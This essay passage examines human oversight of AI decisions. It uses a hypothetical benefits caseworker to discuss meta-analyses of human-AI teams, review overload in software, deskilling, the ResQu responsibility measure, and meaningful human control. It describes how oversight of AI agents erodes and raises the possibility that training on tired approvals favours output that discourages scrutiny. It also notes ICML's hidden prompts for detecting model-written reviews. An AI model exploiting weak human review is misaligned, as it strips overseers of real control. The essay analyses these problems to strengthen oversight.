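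In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in a meta-analysis. People working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Margondai and colleagues report that the result depended on which was stronger. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the researchers looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to hope that newer systems would be easier to work with.

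The evidence on generative AI gives that hope little support. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

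AI agents did most of the work for the new meta-analysis, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results vary widely, and the experiments that measured AI alone may be unusual. But the main finding matches that of the 2024 analysis, even though the two share almost no studies.

These averages cover many kinds of cooperation, such as writing a story with a chatbot, and only some of the experiments resemble a caseworker approving flags. Bail hearings are closer to the caseworker's situation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release a defendant. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed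 the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

If the fraud product is more accurate than the caseworker, she might make fewer mistakes by signing everything it produces, and her review would then protect nobody. If she is more accurate, the office has to ask why the product goes first. Review makes most sense when she has information the product lacks, such as that a claimant has just moved. Vaccaro and colleagues found some support for this, because combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. They also found larger gains over unaided people when the AI gave explanations, but explanations may help people accept good advice without helping them spot bad advice. Both findings are exploratory and may reflect other differences between the studies.

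### More work than anyone can read

Experiments usually fix the number of cases to check, but at work AI can increase it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before merging.

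Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests submitted per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounts for only part of this increase. The main estimate is that AI multiplied submissions by 1.46, but this is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

Total volume grew faster than the average, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and these were also getting longer. The company responded mostly by automating:

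| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals might have followed a careful reading, but it would be surprising if the number that did had also doubled.

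If human review had been catching serious faults, we might expect the company's software to get worse. He and his colleagues looked at reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem. As a share of all pull requests, reverts stayed flat or fell slightly.

Quality may have held up, either because AI wrote good code or because automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, in which case much of the old human review was unnecessary. But a revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, and fewer people were reading the code. An undiscovered security hole does not cause a revert, and neither does working code that nobody understands. If review gets worse and people also notice fewer faults afterwards, the revert rate can stay flat while the software deteriorates.

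He and colleagues also caution that developers may use AI for safer changes, and that a large increase in pull requests lowers the share that are reverts. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times, less than the 1.8 times for pull requests overall. The share of pull requests merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, but merging is weak evidence of quality once review has become more lenient. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

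The benefits office would face the same ambiguity if it judged its reviews by the number of successful appeals. A low number could mean that the suspensions were right, or that honest claimants did not know how to appeal.

Reviewers in open-source software, which anyone can read and propose changes to, seem to be coping better in some respects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of AI agents' proposed changes (pull requests) merged without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for people's pull requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than people's did.

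But Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects had fewer human review comments per line of code as output grew. These findings are compatible, because a project can have somebody look at every change while each line gets less attention. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

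Software is in some ways an easy case because a developer can run tests and undo a bad change within minutes. The caseworker cannot test a suspension before signing it, and reversing it later does not undo an eviction it has caused.

### Loss of skill

People who check AI output instead of doing the work themselves may gradually lose the skill that checking requires. The best-known evidence comes from Polish colonoscopy clinics. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that began using AI to highlight possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After the AI arrived, the doctors used it for only some patients, so the study could measure how well they then performed without it.

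In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate.

The study cannot establish why the detection rate dropped, because it was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the highlighting and looked less carefully without it, but anything else that changed at the same time could also explain the drop. Workload, for example, rose from 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including the 734 performed with AI, and tired or hurried doctors find less. The detection rate with AI was also only 25.3%, lower than the rate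 before AI arrived. If loss of skill were the only cause, the AI should have made up for it. Different patients or a heavier schedule could have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have been less attentive on days without AI, which they could correct much more quickly than a lost skill. The cause makes no difference to a patient with a missed adenoma, but a clinic would need to know it to decide whether to retrain its doctors or change their schedule.

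The evidence is firmer that AI can prevent people from learning a skill in the first place. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers who were learning to use an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors, and on average they did not work significantly faster. Similarly, a caseworker hired after the fraud product arrived may have to judge investigations without ever having done one from beginning to end.

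### Authority and feedback

The caseworker has the authority to refuse any suspension, but doing so may take her more time and expose her to blame. If she has to write a reason to reverse a flag but can approve one with a click, approving saves her time. If she reverses a flag and the claimant turns out to be a fraudster, the mistake is visibly hers. The mock jurors were more lenient toward doctors who had followed an AI system's bad advice, which suggests that she would be right to worry about blame.

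Accountability may also make people check more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. This suggests that accountability for reviewers is not always pointless. It supports holding the reviewer accountable for how well she checks, provided that she has the means to check, but accountability does not give her more than 12 minutes to do it.

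Even a diligent reviewer needs to find out when she was wrong. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) argues that people need feedback on performance to learn where an AI system is strong or weak, though too many warnings can lead them to ignore all warnings. In the benefits office, feedback is scarce and lopsided. The caseworker might hear about a wrong suspension if the claimant appeals and someone tells her the result. She will rarely hear about fraud she let through by reversing a flag, and she never sees the fraud the product missed. After reviewing about 10,000 flags in a year, she may still not know whether a shared address is a good sign of fraud.

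### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these problems reinforce each other when AI systems act by themselves. Because an agent can do damage halfway through a task, someone has to watch it work, not just check the result. But an agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a person can follow, and it keeps asking for permission to continue, so people start to approve by habit. They also do less of the underlying work, which makes them worse at judging it over time.

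The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An operator of a reliable automated system gets little practice, yet has to take over in the rare and difficult cases the system cannot handle.

Mitchell and colleagues add a step to Bainbridge's argument. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could favour such summaries without anyone intending it, and the next round of review would be even weaker. This loop is plausible, but they present it only as a possibility and do not measure it. Some of their evidence for mental decline is also thin, such as developers' accounts of their own boredom and a study of brain activity during essay writing.

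Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that somebody still has to read them. The results with CORA's citations support that reply. A third objection is that well-aligned systems will not need much oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such systems, and that training on people's preferences can't produce them if people prefer answers that discourage scrutiny.

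The proposed remedies include asking reviewers to record their own view before seeing the AI's, scheduling breaks, rotating staff, having people regularly do the work unaided, and removing targets that reward volume. Recording a view first isn't enough. The physicians who worked with CORA all recorded an answer first, and they still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

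Planted errors look more promising. Suppose the benefits office secretly adds 10 false flags to each week's list, with safeguards so that no real payment stops. If the caseworker catches 9 of them, her low reversal rate probably means that the product is good, but if she catches 2, it probably means that she has stopped looking. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to punish people. An office that did so would be blaming the caseworker for a problem it had created by allowing only 12 minutes for each flag.

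### Checking the system as a whole

Checking AI systems can involve more than a reviewer looking at one case at a time. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present a framework from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce risk. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so an organisation cannot show that its oversight is effective just by having someone sign each decision.

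Oversight can be effective in three increasingly demanding ways. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to recognise bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to reject bad outputs and accept good ones reliably enough that the two together outperform either alone. The experiments suggest that synergy is unusual, at least where the AI is better than the person. An organisation that relies on synergy should have to show that it is achieving it.

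Gaube and colleagues also distinguish layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person can stop or change an individual output before it does harm, as the caseworker is supposed to do. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns across many cases, which leads to changes in the system or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. The layers can support each other, because people who study many cases can find errors that don't show up in a single case.

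The benefits office could turn a one-off test on old claims into a monthly check, with an experienced investigator reviewing 50 random new flags without seeing the product's reasons. She would have the time, skill and independent evidence that the caseworker lacks. If many of the wrong flags involved a shared address, she could tell the office to stop using that signal and warn the caseworker about it. The office would regain some of the knowledge it lost when the work moved to the product, even if the caseworker's review remained weak.

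Bodkin and colleagues propose checking people's understanding instead, through comprehension audits. Independent auditors would choose a piece of AI-assisted research and ask the team responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it. Auditing a sample can be enough to reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits.

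The audits are only a proposal, designed for laboratories that build advanced AI, and they test whether people understand a system rather than whether it is right. They would also be expensive for an ordinary office. The investigator's monthly sample is cheaper but slow, so it might prevent later errors without helping a man whose rent money has already stopped.

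## Measuring a person's share in a decision

Sample checks and planted errors can show whether a reviewer catches mistakes. An organisation may also want to know how much she affects its decisions. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of this that runs from 0, when the system alone determines the outcome, to 1, when the system has no influence.

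They call this number responsibility, meaning causal responsibility, which they treat as a matter of degree and contrast with role responsibility. The caseworker in the benefits office has role responsibility for all 196 suspensions she signs, but her causal share in them might be large or tiny.

### Entropy

The measure relies on entropy, a concept from information theory that describes how uncertain an outcome is before anyone knows it. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. That makes 1 bit for an outcome with a chance of one half, 2 bits for one quarter and 3 bits for one eighth. Entropy is the average surprise, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability:

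H = the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all outcomes

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the office suspended every payment, the entropy would be 0, because the outcome would be certain. It actually suspends 196 payments in 1,000, so the entropy is 0.196 × log₂(1/0.196) + 0.804 × log₂(1/0.804) = 0.461 + 0.253 = 0.714 bits. This is lower than the entropy of a coin toss because anyone who always guessed "not suspended" would be right about 80% of the time.

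Now suppose the person guessing first sees the product's list of flags. In most cases, the list gives the answer away. Douer and Meyer define the human share as the uncertainty that remains at this point, divided by the uncertainty at the start:

Share = H(outcome, given the automation's variables) / H(outcome)

The system's variables are the information it gathered, its analysis of that information and the action it selected. The model assumes that only the system and the person affect the outcome, so any part of the outcome that the system's variables cannot predict must come from the person.

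### Two weeks in the benefits office

The calculation is short for a product that only flags claims or passes them. The table compares the original week with an invented one in which the caseworker also sees the unflagged claims. In the invented week, she reverses 80 flags and suspends 40 payments that the product had passed.

| | 4 reversals, no unflagged claims suspended | 80 reversals, 40 unflagged claims suspended |
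|---|---|---|
| Payments suspended | 196 of 1,000 | 160 of 1,000 |
| Uncertainty at the start | 0.714 bits | 0.634 bits |
| Uncertainty left for a flagged claim | 0.141 bits (she reverses 2%) | 0.971 bits (she reverses 40%) |
| Uncertainty left for an unflagged claim | 0 bits (she suspends none) | 0.286 bits (she suspends 5%) |
| Average uncertainty left | 0.2 × 0.141 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.028 bits | 0.2 × 0.971 + 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.423 bits |
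| Her share | 0.028 / 0.714 = 0.04 | 0.423 / 0.634 = 0.67 |

A share of 0.67 means that the product's list left two thirds of the uncertainty about her decisions, not that she made two thirds of them. She and the product agreed on 880 of the 1,000 claims, but most of her decisions were easy to guess even without the list.

The calculation can also overstate her share if it leaves out information the product showed her. Suppose the product displays a risk score beside each flag, and her 80 reversals are the 80 flags with the lowest scores. Anyone who knew the scores could have predicted those reversals, so the only uncertainty left would be about the unflagged claims. Her share would fall to 0.229 / 0.634, or 0.36.

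### When following the system is the best policy

Douer and Meyer also calculate the share that a perfectly rational person would have. They assume that the person and the system each have their own imperfect evidence, work toward the same goal, and differ in how well they can tell real cases from false ones. They also assume that the person knows how good the system is. The better the system, the more weight she should give its advice, and the smaller her share becomes.

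Ability is measured here by sensitivity, the distance in standard deviations between the average readings for real and false cases. The calculated human share falls below 20% once the system's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, and is very close to zero at more than three times. In the limiting case, the person should always follow the system and contributes nothing, though she may still have the job of deciding, with full authority to refuse.

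A caseworker's share in a decision should be larger if she and the system's designers want different things. A vendor might set its product to catch as much fraud as possible, while the caseworker worries more about cutting off an honest claimant's rent money. The product's flags are then a poorer guide to what she should do, even if it is much better than she is at spotting fraud.

A person's share in a decision can be exactly zero. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes such a case at a cheese factory in Israel. A sensor alerts the control room when a milk tank is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. If the sensor is wrong, the detergent ruins the milk. The sensor is wrong about once a month across 30 tanks, so 99.975% of alerts are correct. The operators estimate that they can tell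 from memory whether a tank is empty about 90% of the time.

Suppose an alert comes in and the operator thinks the tank still has milk in it. Given both his memory and the alert, the tank is still 99.775% likely to be empty. Checking the tank would delay production by 15 minutes, which costs 750 shekels if the tank is empty, so the expected cost of checking is about 748 shekels. Flushing a tank that contains milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, but this mistake is so unlikely that the expected cost of flushing is only about 11 shekels. He should therefore press the button even when he believes the alert is false, which means that the alert determines his action and his share in the decision is zero.

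Douer and colleagues then gave five employees a story in which an operator followed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. One of the five, a control-room operator, thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility. The other four, a shift supervisor, a quality manager, a finance chief and a production worker, held him fully responsible. In another story, the operator doubted a correct alert and went to check. Three of the five held him responsible for the resulting loss too.

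Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five answers are anecdotal, and the four critics have a better case than the zero suggests. In the first story, the shift supervisor had filled the tank only half an hour before the alert, and a tank usually lasts four hours. The figure of 99.975% is an average over all alerts, and is probably much too high for one that comes so soon after a refill. The supervisor said that the operator could have asked, but the calculation left out a quick call to the supervisor, which might have saved the milk for almost nothing. It allowed only flushing the tank immediately or leaving the control room to inspect it.

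### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes an experiment in which 60 students in Tel Aviv played factory inspectors. They decided which rectangles on a screen were defective items. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified each item. Half the students had an easy version of the task and half a hard one. All of them worked with both a good system, which was right 87% of the time, and a poor one, which was right 69% of the time.

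In a second experiment, 30 other students did the hard task with two good systems. One matched the students' priorities. The other let almost no defective items pass, so it showed a red light for 80% of items, about half of which were fine.

The calculated share is the share a perfectly rational student would have had in the decision. The measured share comes from the students' actual decisions. Felt responsibility is each student's rating of their own contribution, from 1 to 7.

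| Task | System | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Good, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Good, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the calculated and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98, and the measured share and felt responsibility have a correlation of 0.94. Despite the high correlation, the calculated and measured shares can differ greatly in size. For students with the hard task and a good system that shared their priorities, the calculated share was 12%, and the measured share was almost four times as large. A larger human share can also mean worse decisions. In the first experiment, these students were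 worse at telling good items from bad than the system was by itself, so they would have done better to copy it.

The students judged their own contribution fairly accurately, but their judgments depended more on how good they thought the system was than on their measured share. They also had an advantage over the caseworker, since the screen showed them after every decision whether they had been right. If she says she relies very little on the product, her low opinion of it may explain this better than her decisions do.

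Douer and Meyer also found that students judged another person's responsibility much as they judged their own, once the researchers put the ratings on a common scale. The factory's managers, by contrast, judged the operator far more harshly than his fellow operator did. Some of the difference may be because the managers had to deal with the lost milk, while the students had nothing to lose from someone else's mistake.

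### What the number leaves out

Random disagreement raises the share. If the caseworker tossed a coin for each of the 200 flags, she would reverse about 100 of them, and her share would be 0.200 / 0.469, or 0.43. That is more than ten times her share in the original week, but claimants would be no better off. If she ignored the list and picked 200 claims at random to suspend, her share would be about 1. If she did the opposite of what the product recommended every time, her share would be 0, because every decision could still be predicted from the product's list.

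Careful agreement with the system adds nothing to a person's share. A caseworker who spent hours investigating every flag and reversed the 4 wrong ones would have a share of 0.04. So would one who reversed 4 at random without opening a file. The measure counts only what a person contributes beyond the system, so it shows no more than the reversal rate does about how carefully they worked.

The share also barely reflects a duty to prevent rare disasters. Suppose the office handles 50,000 claims in a year and the product flags 10,000. The caseworker reverses only 10 flags, but each reversal saves a family from eviction. Her share for the year would be about 0.003. The severity of different mistakes affects what a rational person would do in the model, but the share counts every decision equally. Someone whose job is to step in once a decade, when a safety system fails, would have a share close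 to zero even if she did that job perfectly.

We also can't judge from an average over many decisions whether a particular decision was sensible. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its risk systems. The chief executive and the co-heads of global equities resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that turns out to be right, given how many false alarms such systems produce.

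One proposal is to score separately how reasonable a single decision was, given what the person knew. In the proposal's example, a system raises an alert that alone would make a problem 72% likely, while the person's own evidence would make it only 1% likely. Together they make it 8% likely, and dismissing the alert has the better expected result. Dismissing it therefore gets the top score of 1, even if the problem turns out to be real.

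The score for the worse choice is less convincing because it depends on the units of the costs and benefits. In this example, accepting the alert scores almost 0. If we divided all the costs and benefits by 100, it would score 0.85, even though the choice would be the same.

None of these numbers determines who is to blame. The caseworker's share might be close to zero because she had no time to look at the files, which would excuse her, or because she had plenty of time and didn't bother, which would be her fault. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants in all, in which people's blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, and not on whether it was a human or a machine. The share also doesn't separate the contributions of the people behind the system. If the caseworker's share is 4%, the other 96% includes the developer's choice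 of training data, the vendor's threshold for a flag and any settings the office chose.

### What an override log could show

The benefits office could calculate the share from its own records. It would need to log the product's recommendation, any score displayed, the product version and the final decision for every claim, including the unflagged ones. A week is too short, since 4 more reversals would raise the caseworker's share from 0.04 to 0.07. Several months would be better, but the method assumes that people and systems behave consistently, so the office should start a new calculation whenever the vendor updates the product.

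The share is most useful for comparisons. If the office assigned flags to two caseworkers at random and one had a share of 0.30 while the other had 0.04, the difference would probably come from how they reviewed the files, not which files they got. A share that dropped every afternoon would suggest tiredness or a backlog. If a caseworker's share fell steadily over six months with the same version of the product, she might be developing automation bias, or she might have learned that the product was usually right. The investigator's monthly sample could help show which.

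The office could also test the caseworker and the product separately on old claims where it knows whether there was fraud, and use the results to estimate what her share ought to be. If she is good at spotting fraud but has a much smaller share than expected, she may need more time. If her share is larger than expected, she may be overruling a product that is better at spotting fraud than she is.

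The test might also show that her share ought to be close to zero. She would then be much like the weapons operator in an example Douer and Meyer discuss, who sits in an isolated room and authorises a weapon to fire each time a light comes on. Her signature would be a poor safeguard however conscientious she was. The office could give her information that the product lacks, for instance by having her ring each claimant before she signs, or it could stop presenting her signature as a check. It should not set her a target for her share, because she could meet it by deciding at random.

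## When it is fair to hold the reviewer accountable

A weapons operator who fires whenever a light comes on has the final say over every shot, but it would be odd to say he controls the weapon. In the 2010s, campaigners and diplomats worried about such arrangements began to demand "meaningful" human control over autonomous weapons. The phrase caught on before anyone had properly defined it, and according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, it remains vague and contested in law.

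Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave a philosophical definition of meaningful human control. They extended Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control to actions that people carry out through machines. Their definition has two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

### Tracking and tracing

Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate it with an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so the classifier got the right answers by detecting snow, and would have called a husky in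 the snow a wolf.

The benefits office wants to stop payments to people who are cheating. If its product flags everyone who shares an address with a relative, it will flag a man who has moved in with his sister whether or not he is cheating. The product doesn't track fraud in his case, even if it is right about most other claimants. But the condition applies to the whole arrangement, including the caseworker. If she would ring him, hear about the sister and reverse the flag, the arrangement still tracks fraud. The office could plant false flags to find out how often she reverses them.

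A system can meet this condition and still be used wrongly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because it gives her an advantage. The weapon does what she wants, so she is in control and culpable for the attack. An office that knowingly bought a product that flags too many cases, to save money, would be in much the same position.

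Philosophers use the word "tracing" for cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to cases with many people and machines. They require that what the system does be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and who also understands that others may justifiably hold them responsible for it.

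The same person needs both kinds of understanding. In one of their examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders will use it properly, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, so a responsibility gap opens. The same could easily happen at the benefits office. The vendor's engineers may know that shared addresses cause false flags but assume somebody at the office will catch them, while the caseworker knows she will have to answer for each suspension but overestimates the product.

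However, only one person has to meet the condition, and that person need not be the caseworker. If the head of the fraud team understood the product thoroughly and accepted responsibility for it, the system might be under meaningful human control even though the caseworker knew as little as before. So an office can satisfy both conditions and still treat her unfairly.

The reviewer does have a duty to check her tools. Van den Hoven developed this idea in earlier work on aircraft with collision avoidance systems, which can steer a plane away from another faster than a pilot can react. A pilot should find out before flying whether the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for a collision he could not prevent once it was imminent. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed him, the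 responsibility may be theirs. Designers have to make such checks reasonably easy.

By the same reasoning, the caseworker should ask how often the product is wrong and tell her manager if 12 minutes is too short to find out. If she raised the problem and the manager did nothing, the manager would be mostly responsible for the mistakes that followed. If she noticed the problem and kept quiet for a year, she would be partly responsible.

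### Ability, authority and responsibility

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), including van den Hoven, tried to turn tracking and tracing into something engineers could use. Drawing on engineering, computer science, philosophy and design, they worked through the theory together and arrived at four properties. They illustrated these with self-driving cars and AI-based hiring but did not test them on working systems.

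| Property | Meaning | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Moral boundaries | People have spelled out where the system can work and where it ought to be used, and it stays within those limits | The office might rule out automatic flags for anyone who would lose their home |
| Compatible understanding | People and the AI system have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits | The caseworker knows what a flag means and which evidence the product cannot see |
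| Ability and authority | People have enough of both to act on their responsibility | She can refuse to sign, and has the time and information to know when she should |
| Links to human decisions | What the system does can be connected to decisions by people who knew they were responsible | Records show who set the threshold for a flag and who settled on 12 minutes |

The requirement about ability and authority bears most directly on fairness to the caseworker. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt the rule, from earlier research on human-machine systems, that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority and her authority should not exceed her ability. Ability includes tools and time as well as skill.

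Suppose a proper investigation takes an hour. The caseworker then has authority over 200 flags a week but can investigate only 40. To follow the rule, the office could hire four more caseworkers, send her only 40 flags, or stop holding her responsible for the 160 she can't investigate. She would still be responsible for spending her 40 hours sensibly, perhaps by starting with the families who would suffer most from a mistake.

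The rule is harder to apply when someone's ability has declined. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention a manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off on an AI system's recommendations, and so loses the ability to use that authority well. If he had plenty of time to review them but didn't bother, it would be perverse to hold him less responsible because of that loss. Ability therefore has to mean what a person could have done with reasonable effort.

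Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system must know at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator must be able to trace any outcome back to the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, which did not require anyone to keep records. With such records, a tribunal that began with the caseworker's signature could, in practice, look beyond it to the other decisions that led to the outcome.

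### Owning a judgement, or deferring to one

These properties describe a well-designed organisation, but a tribunal usually has to assess a single decision. It could ask whether anyone owns the resulting judgement, a question Ye (2026) proposes in *When No One Owns the Judgment*. Someone owns a judgement if they understand it, endorse it and will answer for its consequences. Ye thinks this matters more than whether somebody used AI, which is what institutions tend to ask. An "unowned judgment" is one that AI has shaped and that no accountable person or institution will stand behind.

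The clearest example is peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers. In 2026 the machine learning conference ICML banned language models in one of its two reviewing tracks. It used hidden prompts to identify possible violations and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye points out that detecting a model's use is weak evidence of what the reviewer delegated. A reviewer still owns a criticism if she wrote it and had a model polish the wording, or if she took it from a model, checked it against the paper and can defend it. If she can't explain the criticism, she doesn't own it, although she is formally responsible for it.

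A tribunal could apply this test by asking the caseworker to justify a suspension without reading from the screen. She would probably fail for many of the 196. That would be good evidence that she didn't own those judgements, but it wouldn't show that she was at fault. Ye suggests that institutions identify in advance which judgements a person must be able to explain, defend and correct. If the office included suspensions, it would have to give its caseworkers enough time to do this.

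Ownership is easy to fake. One of the illustrative cases in Ye's short position paper comes from interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists were reluctant to discuss their use of AI because colleagues might think them lazy. A caseworker who expects trouble for relying on the product has a similar reason to say she investigated a file when she didn't. Ye therefore wants people to be able to disclose what AI did without an automatic penalty.

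Sometimes it is reasonable to accept a judgement without being able to reproduce the reasoning behind it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when this is true of AI. The case for complete deference is that if a system is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion may only make you less accurate. The physicians who worked with CORA, for instance, would have done better to copy its answer every time. But a user who sets her own reasons aside completely has nothing left with which to notice a mistake. Lange would have people defer to a system with a well-established advantage unless at least one of these conditions holds:

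- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

We can use these conditions to divide responsibility between the office and the caseworker, although Lange does not do so. The office can much more easily learn where the product works and what errors it tends to make. The caseworker can more easily notice that a colleague disagrees or that a claimant has just moved. The office is at fault if she accepts a flag because it wrongly told her that the product was reliable for such claims, but she is at fault if the file contained a letter about the move and she had time to read it.

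She may also have a duty to look for evidence. Lange's conditions cover evidence that a user already has, so on their own they would excuse the cheese factory operator for not ringing the supervisor before he flushed the tank.

A caseworker who defers to the product can take responsibility for that decision. This eases the apparent conflict between Lange's conditions and Ye's test, which arises because Ye expects a person to defend a judgement from her own understanding. The caseworker might tell a tribunal that the product had been right about 98% of similar claims and that she had looked for signs of a recent move and found none. The tribunal could check both statements, but it would have very little to assess if she said only that the screen showed a high score.

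Lange thinks few current AI systems meet the requirements for deference, although some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

### Answering for what other people know

People have always answered for epistemic work they did not do, and modern institutions depend on this practice. The argument against the mismatch treats it as a problem.

Nobody concludes that it is unfair to put scientists' names on a large team's paper because they can't each vouch for all the evidence behind it. As Koskinen (2023) recounts in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, the philosopher John Hardwig pointed out in the 1980s that no single member of such a team can do so. Each has to trust colleagues, often without the expertise to check their work. Hardwig thought much of our knowledge ultimately rests on such trust.

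Ministers answer for far more than they could know. In 1954 the British minister of agriculture, Thomas Dugdale, resigned over his officials' handling of farmland at Crichel Down. In the parliamentary debate, the home secretary said that a minister need not defend an official's conduct if he disapproved of it and had not known about it beforehand, but that he still had to tell Parliament what had gone wrong.

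Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, calls such arrangements divisions of deliberative labour. A child who avoids a hot stove because her parents told her to is as safe from burns as one who understands the danger. Ferreira calls following guidance without knowing what justifies it "mere conformity", and argues that it is often good for us because it lets us accomplish more than we could alone. Even courts sometimes accept another court's conclusion while deliberately avoiding its reasoning, perhaps because the judges feel they lack the expertise to assess it.

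If all this is acceptable, the caseworker's position may be ordinary. At least three grounds might justify holding someone accountable without asking whether they understood the evidence.

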